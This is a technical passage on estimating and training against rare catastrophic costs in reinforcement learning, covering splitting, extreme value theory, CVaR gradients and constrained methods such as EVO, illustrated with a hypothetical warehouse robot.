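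For a policy that acts over many steps, a more natural way to vary the copies is to keep each dangerous run up to a branching point and simulate only the rest again, as *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) does for drives. In the warehouse, the simulator could save its state when a rack first tilts past the current level, then continue from there many times with different random events.

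Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million. If a tenth of the cases survive at each level, splitting reaches it in six levels, because

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

With N = 1,000, each factor has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or about 9.5 percent, if the copies behave like independent draws. The squared errors add, so the product has a relative error of about 23 percent. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million episodes for the same accuracy, while splitting uses 6,000. In general, the number of episodes needed grows with log(1/p) for splitting and with 1/p for plain sampling (*SCARCE*, 2026). A catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion takes three more levels with splitting, but a thousand times as many episodes with plain sampling.

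In practice the copies are not independent, because many of them descend from the same few survivors, and they must be perturbed many times before they differ enough. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 cases and perturbed every copy 1,000 times at each level, or about 50 million runs to estimate a probability of one in a million. In the ideal case, the error would be about 7 percent, and plain sampling would need about 185 million runs to match it. Splitting therefore reduces the number of runs by less than a factor of four at this rarity, although the reduction grows quickly for rarer events. Fifty million runs are also practical only when each run is fast, as it is for a small neural network, since at one minute per run they would take 95 years.

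### Tests on a neural network and a driving policy

Webb and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. They tested 500 properties that the network should have, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found a violation of each of these, while plain sampling missed the 8 rarest even with 10 billion samples. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. The two estimates agreed wherever violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

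No input violates the other 328 properties, so the level would keep rising without ever reaching a failure. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. Both methods correctly gave zero for all 328. For a system without a formal proof, a zero from splitting doesn't rule out failures. As in any search that finds none, the copies may have explored the wrong cases.

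Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied splitting to a whole driving policy in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. The severity score was the shortest time to collision during a ten-second drive, and anything under 0.1 seconds counted as a failure. OpenPilot failed in about 1 in 10,000 simulations, or once every 1,250 miles. The simulator had no radar, so a car with radar might avoid some of these crashes.

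For these failures, the variance of the splitting estimate was up to ten times lower than that of plain sampling with the same number of simulations, a much smaller gain than the ideal calculation suggests. For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, plain sampling did better. The reference value came from roughly 160,000 plain simulations, which would contain only about 16 failures, so it is uncertain by about 25 percent. Norden and colleagues warn that relying on a single score introduces a bias, and suggest using several.

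### Misleading severity scores

A severity score can rank failures correctly and still mislead if it ranks near misses badly. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives several such examples for a common version of splitting. In one, a system has two inputs, x and y, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system fails if x exceeds 4 or y exceeds 5, and large values of x cause about 99 percent of the failures.

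The score in this example is a safety margin that reaches 0 at failure. As y increases, the margin shrinks quickly at first and then slowly. As x increases, it shrinks slowly until x passes 3.5, then quickly. The probabilities of reaching each margin through x and through y follow from the bell curve:

| Margin | Probability of reaching it through x | Probability of reaching it through y |
|---|---|---|
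| 0.3 | 0.00011 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 0.00007 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 |
| 0 (failure) | 0.00003 | 0.0000003 |

At a margin of 0.3, more than 99 percent of the dangerous cases have a large y. Breitung used 500 samples per level, and a first batch of that size will hardly ever contain an x above 3.5, so nearly all the survivors and their copies have a large y. By the time a large x becomes the more likely cause of failure, none of the copies are close to having one, and small perturbations will not produce one. A run that finds only the failures caused by a large y gives an estimate of about 0.0000003, roughly 110 times too low.

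Changing the score would fix this without changing the system. If the margin were the smaller of 4 − x and 5 − y, cases with a large x would be more common at every level, so splitting would retain them and give the right answer. But the engineers would have to know about both kinds of failure to choose that score. Nothing in the output of the misleading run would prompt them to look for another kind, because a tenth of the cases survive at each level, as they should.

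The same problem could arise with the warehouse robot. Suppose again that 40 percent of its catastrophes happen on the wet ramp and 60 percent when low sun blinds the camera. On the ramp, racks tilt a little before they fall. In low sun, the robot drives straight into a rack that has not moved. If the score is the tilt of the rack, a low-sun episode scores zero until impact, so splitting discards it at the first level. The estimate will probably be about 0.000004 instead of 0.00001, the same error as in importance sampling with a proposal aimed at the ramp.

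Even a fair score does not guarantee that the copies will cover every kind of failure. Breitung also ran splitting 50 times on a system with four equally likely failure regions. Nine runs found all four, 29 found three, 11 found two, and one found only one. He warns that missing regions could make estimates too low. It need not do so in this example, because the four regions are mirror images and survivors in any region have the same chance of reaching the next level. When the regions are unequal, missing one does matter. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes how the copies can get trapped in one region and make the estimate inaccurate. Its version of splitting chooses the levels to keep samples in several directions.

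### The threshold theorem

Extreme value theory can do without a simulator because distributions that look very different overall have similar tails. Choose a high threshold u, and consider only the episodes whose cost C exceeds it. Their excesses are the amounts Y = C − u. As u rises towards the highest possible cost, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution,

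P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale and ξ is the shape parameter. August Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved this in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975.

The theorem requires that the highest cost in a batch of n episodes, shifted and rescaled by constants that may depend on n, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows. That distribution must not be concentrated at a single point. Khayyer, Vinel and Kennedy (2024), in *Efficient Global Estimation of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, state the theorem as an equivalence, so the Pareto shape appears if and only if this condition holds. All the common continuous distributions satisfy it, including the uniform, the normal and the exponential. Fitting the curve to data also assumes that the episodes are independent and come from one unchanging policy. The theorem does not specify how high the threshold has to be.

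The sign of ξ determines what kind of tail it is:

- If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a highest possible cost, u − σ/ξ.
- If ξ is 0, the formula becomes P(Y > y) = e^(−y/σ), and the tail thins out exponentially.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the probability of exceeding a very high cost c falls only in proportion to c^(−1/ξ).

Suppose that k of n episodes exceed the threshold. The probability of a cost above any higher level c is then about

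P(C > c) ≈ (k/n) × (1 + ξ(c − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to α and solving for c gives the value at risk. Averaging over everything beyond it gives the CVaR. With s = k/(nα),

value at risk = u + (σ/ξ) × (s^ξ − 1)

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Both formulas require α < k/n, and the second also requires ξ < 1. For ξ = 0, they become u + σ ln s and u + σ(1 + ln s).

### A worked extrapolation

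Take a different robot, whose costs vary smoothly and have no obvious maximum. In 10,000 episodes, 100 cost more than 10, and the fitted scale is 4. The owners want the CVaR for a tail fraction of 0.00001. The worst 0.00001 of 10,000 episodes is a tenth of an episode, so there is nothing to average. The formulas still give an answer. Here s = 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000, and the rest depends on the shape:

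| Shape ξ | Value at risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 59 |
| 0.3 | 103 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 255 | 508 |

The fitted shape ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. For ξ = 0.3 and k = 100, the standard error is 0.13. Shapes of 0.1 and 0.5 are each about one and a half standard errors from 0.3, so the data can hardly rule out either, yet their CVaRs differ by a factor of more than eight.

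The scale estimate is also uncertain, and its errors partly offset those in the shape. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) derives a standard error that accounts for both. In this case it is about 92, for an estimate of 148. To reduce it to a tenth of the estimate, the engineers would need about 390,000 episodes, compared with about 3.3 million if they averaged the worst episodes directly. Extrapolation therefore needs about one-eighth as many episodes, provided that the tail has the generalized Pareto form.

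The CVaR formula breaks down at ξ = 1, however well the tail is fitted, because the mean excess over the threshold is σ/(1 − ξ), which grows without limit as ξ approaches 1. When ξ is 1, doubling a high cost halves the probability of exceeding it. Costs between 1,000 and 2,000 then add about as much to the mean as costs between 2,000 and 4,000, or between 4,000 and 8,000, and so on without end, so the mean is infinite. Real damage has some physical limit, so a fitted shape of 1 or more means that the expected cost depends on where that limit is, and engineers have to find the limit by some means other than the fit.

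Some fitting methods conceal this. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use the mean m and variance v of the excesses:

ξ = ½ × (1 − m²/v), σ = ½ × m × (1 + m²/v).

These formulas are easy to compute, but they always give a shape estimate ξ below one half, however heavy the tail is. Pérez Mendoza and Godin state this restriction, which arises because the method assumes a finite variance, and a generalized Pareto tail has one only if ξ is below one half. An engineer who applied the formulas to a heavier tail would get a plausible estimate with no sign that it was wrong. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable, doesn't have this limit.

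### Choosing the threshold and correcting the bias

The engineers also have to choose the threshold u. A low threshold leaves many excesses, but they may not follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so the estimate is biased. A high threshold reduces this bias but leaves few excesses, so the estimate is noisy.

Analysts used to pick a threshold by judgement, often from a plot. Troop, Godin and Yu automate the choice in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019), using a method that Brian Bader and colleagues published in 2018. They try 50 thresholds, from the 70th percentile of the costs upward. At each threshold, they fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses and test the goodness of fit. A stopping rule then selects a threshold just above those the tests reject.

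Passing such a test is weak evidence of a good fit, as Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out. It means only that the data did not contradict the curve. A test on 100 excesses has little power to detect a poor fit, and it cannot check the fit above the highest observed cost. Their program falls back on the ordinary sampled CVaR when every threshold fails the test.

The 2021 paper corrects the bias instead of trying to avoid it. If A measures how far the tail above the threshold still is from the exact Pareto form, and ρ (zero or negative) describes how quickly this gap closes at higher thresholds, the fitted shape is too high by about

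A × (1 + ξ) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + ξ − ρ)).

Troop and colleagues estimate A and ρ from the same data and subtract this error from the shape estimate. They correct the scale in a similar way, and finally the CVaR. A lower threshold then introduces less error, so they can use more of the data. The correction is least reliable when ρ is close to 0, because the tail then approaches its final form very slowly.

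### Savings in data

Both papers compare extrapolation with plain averaging on distributions whose true CVaR is known. The 2019 study drew up to 5,000 costs one at a time and estimated the CVaR for the worst 0.1 percent after each draw. Even with 5,000 costs, plain averaging used only about five of them. In most settings, extrapolation did worse than averaging at first and better later. With few excesses, the fitted shape ξ sometimes came close to 1, and dividing by 1 − ξ made the estimate extremely large. Troop and colleagues therefore discarded every threshold that gave a shape above 0.9, but this biases the estimate if the true shape is higher than that.

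The same pattern appeared when a program had to learn which of five actions had the lowest CVaR. Plain averaging picked the right action more often in the early rounds, and extrapolation did so later. Extrapolation therefore did worse when data were scarcest, which is when engineers most need a better estimate.

The 2021 study used larger samples, from 5,000 to 50,000 costs, and only heavy-tailed distributions. It estimated the CVaR of the worst 0.2 percent. The corrected estimate had the lowest typical error except in a few cases with 5,000 costs. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value nearly 95 percent of the time for most of the distributions, but only 73 percent of the time for the worst one, even with 50,000 costs. That distribution has ρ close to 0, and the engineers would not normally know if theirs did too.

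A harsher verdict comes from Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions*. They asked how many samples it takes to estimate a small probability p to within a given percentage, depending on what the analyst assumes about the distribution:

| Assumption | Growth in the number of samples |
|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 1/p |
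| Normal, with known variance | log(1/p) |
| Normal with unknown variance, exponential, or simple Pareto | log²(1/p) |
| Generalized Pareto, with ξ below one half | log(1/p) to the power (1 + 2ξ)/ξ, or 2 if that is larger |

The last row looks much better than plain sampling, but for ξ = 0.4 the power is 4.5, and the constants are large. In their simulations, the generalized Pareto fit needed more samples than plain sampling for probabilities of about one in a million and above, even though the data came from a generalized Pareto distribution. For another heavy-tailed distribution, the fit did not estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10 percent at any threshold they tried, even with more than a billion samples. Plain sampling would need about 384 million.

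These results conflict less with Troop and colleagues' than they seem to. Ahn and colleagues estimate the shape with a method designed for a much broader class of tails, which converges slowly on generalized Pareto data. Maximum likelihood converges faster when the model is exactly right, which explains the eightfold saving in the worked example. Ahn and colleagues also require 10 percent accuracy, while Troop and colleagues only compare two rough estimates to see which is closer.

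The choice of model can matter more than the choice of method. Ahn and colleagues describe a data set with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. Fitting a normal distribution puts the probability of a value above 16.3 at about 0.000004. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the same data gives a probability about a thousand times higher. Assuming a thin tail greatly reduces the number of samples needed, but the data contain few or no values in the far tail with which to check that assumption.

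### Disasters from a different process

In the warehouse, a perfect fit can still give a useless estimate. Suppose the engineers have 10,000 clean episodes, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 4, and set the threshold at 3.6. About 1,000 episodes exceed it, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. These excesses have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of about 0.0133, so the moment formulas give ξ = −1 and σ = 0.4.

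The fit is exact because an even spread is a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape of −1. There is therefore no bias to correct and no misfit for a goodness-of-fit test to detect. The fitted tail ends at 3.6 + 0.4 = 4, so an episode that costs 1,000,000 is impossible under this model. The fitted CVaR for the worst 0.00001 of episodes is 4.00, while the true value is 1,000,000. More clean episodes would only narrow the error margin around 4.

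A batch that contains a catastrophe is no easier to fit, because no single smooth curve can describe both scraped boxes and falling racks. With one cost of 1,000,000 among the 1,000 excesses, the same formulas give a shape of almost 0.5 and a scale of about 500. The estimated CVaR of the worst 1 percent is then about 5,300, compared with a true value of about 1,004. The fitted curve also implies that about one episode in ten costs more than 5, but only one in 100,000 does.

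This example does not contradict the threshold theorem, because the theorem's condition does not hold. In a large enough batch, the highest cost is always exactly 1,000,000, so the distribution of the maximum collapses to a single point. If catastrophic damage varied smoothly between, say, 800,000 and 1,200,000, the theorem could apply, but only for thresholds within that range. Ordinary costs would still be irrelevant, and a batch without catastrophes would contain no costs above the threshold. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains policies on a fitted tail of this kind, so the same condition matters there.

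A better severity score can help. Suppose that racks fall only on the wet ramp, as the engineers first believed, and that a rack falls once it tilts past 15 degrees. In 10,000 episodes, 100 racks tilt more than 3 degrees, and the fit gives a shape of 0 and a scale of 1.74 degrees. The estimated failure probability is then

0.01 × e^(−12/1.74) ≈ 0.00001,

which is correct, although no rack has fallen. Tilt works where cost did not because a rack that falls has first tilted by 5 degrees, then by 10. The near misses and the catastrophe come from the same process.

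The estimate is still very uncertain because the standard error of the shape is 0.1. With the scale unchanged, a shape of 0.1 would raise the failure probability to about 0.00005, and a shape of −0.1 would lower it to about 0.00000008. At a shape of −0.15, the fitted tail would end at 14.6 degrees, which would mean that no rack could ever fall. The expected-cost budget allows a failure probability of 0.000003, so the engineers cannot tell from this fit whether the robot meets the budget.

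If low sun causes most of the catastrophes, we can't learn about them from the tilt data, just as we couldn't from the costs. An engineer can argue that a particular disaster develops through observable near misses, but has to base that argument on knowledge of the machine.

Splitting has an advantage here because it simulates all the way to the catastrophe. If the rack's behaviour changes at 12 degrees, for example because its load starts to slide, the simulated racks will fall more often beyond that angle, and the estimate will reflect this. A curve fitted to tilts of 3 to 8 degrees will miss the change. But splitting still uses early scores to choose which episodes to continue. In another of Breitung's examples, one of two inputs follows a bell curve up to 3.5 and has a much heavier tail beyond that. The samples move towards the failures that would be most likely if the bell curve continued,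 and away from the heavy tail, where failures are most likely.

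## Training a policy against an estimated tail cost

So far the policy has stayed fixed while engineers tested it. During training, each estimate changes the policy, so an error in the estimate changes what the robot learns.

### The multiplier

A common way to train under an expected-cost constraint is to maximise

E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d),

where the multiplier λ is the weight on cost. After each batch of episodes, the program adjusts the multiplier:

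new λ = max(0, λ + η × (estimated cost − d)).

Here η is a step size, and the multiplier never falls below zero. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with the same mean cost change the multiplier by the same amount, no matter how much their tails differ.

Suppose the warehouse engineers train their robot in batches of 100 episodes, with a step size of 1 and the usual budget of 5. A rack falls in about 1 batch in 1,000.

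| | 999 batches in 1,000 | 1 batch in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling racks | 0 | 1 |
| Estimated expected cost | about 2 | about 10,002 |
| Change in the multiplier, ignoring the floor at zero | −3 | +9,997 |

The average change is 0.999 × (−3) + 0.001 × 9,997 ≈ +7, which is correct because the true expected cost of 12 is 7 over budget. But no single batch produces a change near +7.

A training run of 100 batches has a 90 percent chance of containing no catastrophe. If it contains none, the multiplier soon falls to zero, and the robot can drive faster and scrape more boxes until its ordinary costs alone average 5. The batches don't show whether the extra speed also brings down more racks.

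If a rack does fall, the multiplier jumps to about 10,000. A scrape that costs 1 now cancels about 10,000 units of reward, so the robot may learn to stand still. Even with no further costs, the multiplier falls by only 5 per batch and takes about 2,000 batches, or 200,000 episodes, to return to zero. During that time the penalty applies to scrapes and hard braking, because these are the only costs in the new batches, which contain no information about which actions bring down racks.

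A smaller step size makes the multiplier smoother but doesn't improve the estimate. With η = 0.0001, a catastrophe raises the multiplier by about 1 and a clean batch lowers it by 0.0003, but the changes still take thousands of batches to average out to the right value. Capping large changes does more harm. If the engineers limit each increase to 10, the average change becomes about −2.99, and the multiplier drifts in the wrong direction.

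A CVaR constraint on the worst 1 percent has the same problem on a larger scale. With 100 episodes, the estimate is the cost of the worst episode, so the multiplier falls by about 1 after a batch with no catastrophe and rises by about 1,000,000 after a batch with one.

Multipliers can be unstable even on tasks without such rare disasters. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports large oscillations in PPO-Lagrangian, a standard multiplier method. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs, a simulated walking robot trained with an adjustable multiplier earned 2,715 during training, but its final policy earned −628. They therefore kept the multiplier fixed for each task, at values from 0.06 to 30, and those policies averaged 2,656 on the same task. They acknowledge that a single run is weak evidence that fixed multipliers are better in general. Fixing the multiplier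 also means choosing the penalty by hand, which constrained training was supposed to avoid.

### Choosing the best earner

Suppose the engineers train 20 policies, test each for 10,000 episodes, and deploy whichever passing policy earns the most. Nineteen of the policies never bring down a rack. The twentieth saves time by cutting close to the racks, so it earns the most, and it has the usual failure probability of 0.00001. It passes the test 90 percent of the time, and the engineers choose it whenever it passes. They therefore select a dangerous policy 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if they picked one of the 20 at random.

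A longer test helps, but its length has to account for the number of candidates. In a test of 300,000 episodes, a policy with this failure probability has only a 5 percent chance of passing. If 10 of the 20 policies are dangerous and earn more than the others, the chance that at least one of them passes is 40 percent. To reduce that chance to about 5 percent, the engineers would need to test each policy for about 530,000 episodes.

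The effect depends on risky policies earning more reward than safe ones. If they earned no more, choosing the policy with the highest reward would be no better than choosing at random, as it was among Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agents that never failed in testing. In the warehouse, the choice is worse than random because the shortcut that endangers the racks also earns the extra reward.

Training makes a similar selection in small steps. Each update favours actions that earn more reward for the same estimated cost, and an action whose harm has not yet appeared in a batch appears harmless. Many training programs also select among policies explicitly. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) evaluated its policies after every 10 training steps and kept the one with the best validation score. It then measured the chosen policy on separate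 test episodes, so the selection did not inflate the reported score. But a fresh test of 10,000 episodes would still miss a disaster as rare as the warehouse's nine times in ten.

### Why CVaR training discards most of each batch

Reinforcement learning often improves a policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. For the CVaR of cost, a standard estimate from N episodes is

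(1/(αN)) × sum over the worst αN episodes of (C − z) × G,

where z is the lowest cost among those worst episodes and G is the direction that makes the actions in that episode more likely. Training moves the opposite way, so actions from the worst episodes become less likely. All other episodes count for nothing. With Greenberg and colleagues' batches of 400 and α = 0.01, the program discards 396 episodes and learns from the remaining four, or really three, since C − z is zero for the least costly of them.

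In the warehouse, a program that trains on so few episodes nearly always learns about scraped boxes and nothing about racks.

Discarding the good episodes can also stop learning altogether. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze. The robot earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. A short path passes a guard, who is present in 20 percent of episodes and then deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. The average deduction over all trips along this path is 6.4 points, so it gives the best average score. But in the worst 5 percent of those trips, the deduction averages about 76 points, so a longer path that avoids the guard has the better CVaR.

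With standard CVaR training at α = 0.05, the robot never learned to take the long path. At one stage it took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5 percent, so the program never used them. After about ten training steps, the worst 5 percent in most batches consisted entirely of episodes in which the robot reached neither the guard nor the target. These all scored −32, so C − z was zero for each and the gradient vanished.

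Greenberg and colleagues prove that this is hard to escape by chance. If a fraction β of a policy's episodes tie for the worst score, with β greater than α, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25, N = 400 and a million steps, this is less than one in ten million.

A catastrophe with a fixed cost can have the same effect. Suppose an early version of the warehouse robot brings down a rack in 2 percent of its episodes. Its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 1,000,000, and would stay the same if the failure rate fell to 1.5 percent. The objective therefore does not improve until failures become rarer than 1 percent, and once they are much rarer than that, the batches no longer contain them.

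### Training on more dangerous conditions

Importance sampling can help with training as well as testing. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) assumes a simulator in which the probability of a rare event can be adjusted. If the event has probability ε per step in reality and ε′ in the simulator, each step with the event gets the weight ε/ε′, and each step without it gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε′).

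Their program also learns the best setting for ε′, which is the share of the total value that comes from the rare event. In the warehouse, the falling rack accounts for 10 of the 12 units of expected cost, so the rack should fall in about five sixths of simulated episodes.

The program updates its estimates by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each state towards the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. This can combine the beginning of one episode with the end of another, so it makes better use of rare data than averaging whole episodes. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that, in systems with finitely many states, one version achieves a given relative accuracy far more efficiently than plain averaging. Temporal-difference learning still needs data about the dangerous transitions.

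Frank and colleagues tested their method on a simulated telecommunications network connecting ten cities. Each link failed about once every four years, and the method raised this rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value converged much faster than that of ordinary temporal-difference learning, which eventually reached the same value. In a test on small random systems, the method was more accurate even though ordinary temporal-difference learning had 2,300 times as many steps.

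These experiments evaluate fixed policies. The method also requires the true rate of the rare event, and the event must not depend on the agent's actions. A broken cable or a gust of wind meets this second condition, but a falling rack does not, because the robot knocks it over. The warehouse engineers could raise the frequency of wet floors only if they already suspected that wet floors were a hazard.

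Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) try to remove that requirement in *OFFER*, which alternates between updating the policy and updating the simulated conditions. It updates the policy to earn more reward, using importance weights to correct for the altered conditions. It then updates the conditions to reduce the variance of the policy's gradient estimate, usually by producing more of the rare events that strongly affect the average result. They also scale the learning rate separately for each policy parameter, because a crash can produce a gradient many times larger than an ordinary episode.

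In experiments on a simulated car and a robot arm, Ciosek and Whiteson found that this method learned better and faster than ordinary training. They prove that the policy converges to a local optimum under several assumptions, including that every situation keeps some probability of being simulated. Choosing the wrong situations to simulate slows convergence but doesn't prevent it. Convergence can still take too long, because the program has to learn which situations matter from the episodes it runs. If low sun has never caused an accident in simulation, the program's variance estimates so far won't lead it to simulate low sun more often.

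CeSoR, an algorithm by Greenberg and colleagues, alters the training conditions and gradually changes the objective. Training starts by optimizing the average over all episodes, so the policy also learns from episodes that go well. The tail fraction then shrinks steadily and reaches its target after 80 percent of training. A version of the cross-entropy method shifts the training conditions towards those where the current policy does badly. A fifth of each batch always comes from the original conditions, in case the policy's weaknesses change.

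In the maze, only the full algorithm learned the long path. Changing the conditions alone did not remove the blindness, and changing the tail fraction alone led the agent back to the short path. In a driving task, a car had to follow an erratic leader closely without hitting it. With α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of cost by 28 percent compared with the other methods, kept a safer distance, and avoided the rare collisions of a policy trained on the average. Standard CVaR training produced a worse CVaR than training that ignored risk.

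The leader braked hard in about 4 percent of these episodes, so a batch of 400 from the original conditions would include about 16 hard-braking episodes. In the warehouse, the robot meets a wet ramp once every 25 batches of that size and brings down a rack once every 250. CeSoR trained for 250 batches in the maze and 500 in the driving task. In a run that long, the sampler would mostly learn which conditions lead to scraped boxes.

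The importance weights would also be wrong for events this rare. To keep training stable, Greenberg and colleagues limit every weight to between 0.2 and 5. If the wet ramp appeared in half the simulated episodes, the correct weight would be 0.0002, so raising it to 0.2 would give each of these episodes 1,000 times its correct weight. The robot might become very careful on ramps, which the owners may well want. But it would no longer be trained towards the stated limit, and the weighted results couldn't be used to estimate the real failure rate.

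### Restarting from dangerous states

Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, change where training episodes begin. Their program saves states from earlier episodes and periodically tests the current policy from each one. It then restarts training more often from the states with the most room for improvement, which it estimates by comparing the current result with the best earlier result from a similar state. A low score alone would be a poor guide because some states are almost hopeless. For example, a robot can learn nothing useful once its rack is already falling.

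On one race-track map, this raised the probability of reaching the goal to 0.74, compared with 0.65 for go-explore, which also restarts from saved states, and 0.50 for ordinary deep Q-learning. Gros and colleagues averaged only over agents that reached the goal at all, so these figures leave out failed training runs.

The periodic evaluations had a margin of error of 5 percentage points on the race track, and the final ones had a margin of 1 point. Both margins are far too large to detect a failure probability of 0.00001 from an ordinary start. Even the 5-point margin might be small enough, though, if the evaluation starts from a state where failure is much more likely. In the original ramp example, the robot brings down a rack in 10 percent of its crossings of the wet ramp, so an evaluation that starts there could distinguish it from a harmless robot.

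The program first has to reach the wet ramp and keep it among the saved states. In 100,000 training episodes, the number Gros and colleagues used for the race track, the warehouse robot would reach the ramp about ten times. Their program regularly cut the saved states to between 127 and 292, depending on the map, keeping those that were poorly learned, unfamiliar or different from one another. A state that seems ordinary until the robot slips might be discarded.

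### Extreme value policy optimization

A training program can extrapolate from the dangerous episodes it already has instead of collecting more. EVAC, an early example published by NS, Wang and colleagues in 2023, used extreme value theory to reduce the variance of estimated extreme returns but did not enforce a cost limit. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization* adds such a limit in an algorithm called EVO.

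EVO starts from constrained policy optimization, which keeps the expected cost within budget and limits how far each update can change the policy. It then adds a safety margin from a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the costs above the mean:

mean cost + (σ/ξ) × ((1 − t)^(−ξ) − 1) ≤ d.

Here t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the above-average episodes that the limit should cover. If t = 0.9, the limit is meant to hold for all but the worst tenth of them. This is a limit on a quantile, so, like a chance constraint, it does not depend on how bad the remaining episodes are.

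The mean is a low threshold for a theorem about the extreme tail. In a clean warehouse batch, costs above the mean of 2 are spread evenly up to 4, so the fit gives ξ = −1 and σ = 2. The margin is then 2t, and the left side of the constraint cannot exceed 4, so the robot passes with a budget of 5 whatever value of t the engineers choose. If a rack falls in one episode of a batch of 100, the mean jumps to about 10,002 and only that episode lies above it, which is too few to fit a curve with two parameters.

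The program also adjusts t during training, raising it when the estimated mean cost is over budget and lowering it when the mean is under. This resembles the multiplier update and has the same weakness. In a clean warehouse run, the estimated mean is below 5, so t falls towards zero and the margin disappears. The constraint then becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint that uses an estimate of 2 when the true mean is 12.

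EVO also has a theoretical guarantee. Even a small policy change can raise the expected cost by more than the program predicts, but the excess has a known bound. If the margin is at least as large as this bound, the new policy's expected cost stays within budget. The guarantee does not cover individual episodes, and it holds only if the calculation starts from the correct expected cost of the current policy.

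#### Fitting and replay

In the main experiments, EVO fitted the tail to 20 samples. With that many, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.22 when the true shape is 0. For a scale of 4 and t = 0.99, the correct margin is about 18, but an estimated shape one standard error too low gives a margin of about 12, and one too high by the same amount gives about 32.

To get more data, EVO reuses costs recorded under earlier policies. It multiplies each old cost by the new policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the old policy's. This misuses importance weights, which should change an episode's weight in the estimate and leave its cost unchanged.

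For example, suppose that every episode costs 3. The old policy chose between two actions equally often, and the new one chooses the first 90 percent of the time. The weights are 1.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second, so EVO would record costs of 5.4 and 0.6. Their average is still 3, but half the episodes appear to exceed a budget of 5, although none does. EVO fits the tail to these values, so the fitted curve partly reflects changes in the policy's choices. The ratio in the published formula also covers only a single action, while correcting the cost of a whole episode would require the product of the ratios over all its steps.

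The fitted distribution varied more in an experiment without the old data. This shows the old data make the fit steadier, but a steadier fit can still be biased.

EVO fits a second curve to unusually high rewards. During experience replay, in which the program learns again from stored data, EVO prioritizes samples that are extreme under either curve. Training without this prioritization gave worse results. Prioritized replay increases the influence of rare costs in the stored data, but it can't supply examples of accidents that haven't happened.

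#### Results

The experiments covered eight simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25, and each method had six runs of 10 million steps per task. EVO soon brought the average cost within budget and kept it there, usually with competitive rewards. Each method also received a score, equal to its average reward divided by the share of episodes that exceeded the budget, plus a small constant. EVO had the best score on seven of the eight tasks, but on the four tasks with a speed limit, EVO and the best competing method were never more than 0.005 apart, with scores between about 0.21 and 0.25. Training EVO took about half an hour longer than constrained policy optimization, which took 11.4 hours.

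Replacing the fitted margin with a constant one kept costs within budget but lowered rewards. On one task, EVO stayed within budget with as few as 10 samples for the fit. These results don't require the fitted tail to be accurate, because any positive margin tightens the limit on the mean. The generalized Pareto distribution matched the recorded costs better than a bell curve did, but the paper did not test whether it predicts costs beyond those recorded.

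### When training can control the tail

After finding that standard algorithms left the worst tenth of navigation episodes far over budget, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint on tasks with many hazards:

- a learned predictor of whether the robot can still avoid a violation, which made training focus on safety wherever the answer was no
- the remaining budget as an extra input to the policy, with a penalty for overspending
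- a multiplier that responds to the tail costs of the ten most recent training episodes
- a neural network that predicts the distribution of future costs for each state and action, with a penalty on the upper part of that distribution.

All four failed in the same way. On the PointGoal1 task, stronger penalties drove the reward towards zero, but the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, over five times the budget. Penalties can apparently stop a robot from doing its task without teaching it to avoid the hazards.

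Tasks in which a simulated body has to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit went much better. Tetteh and Fleming trained a policy with a penalty on predicted tail costs and some extra exploration. With a budget of 25, its average results were:

| Task | Reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
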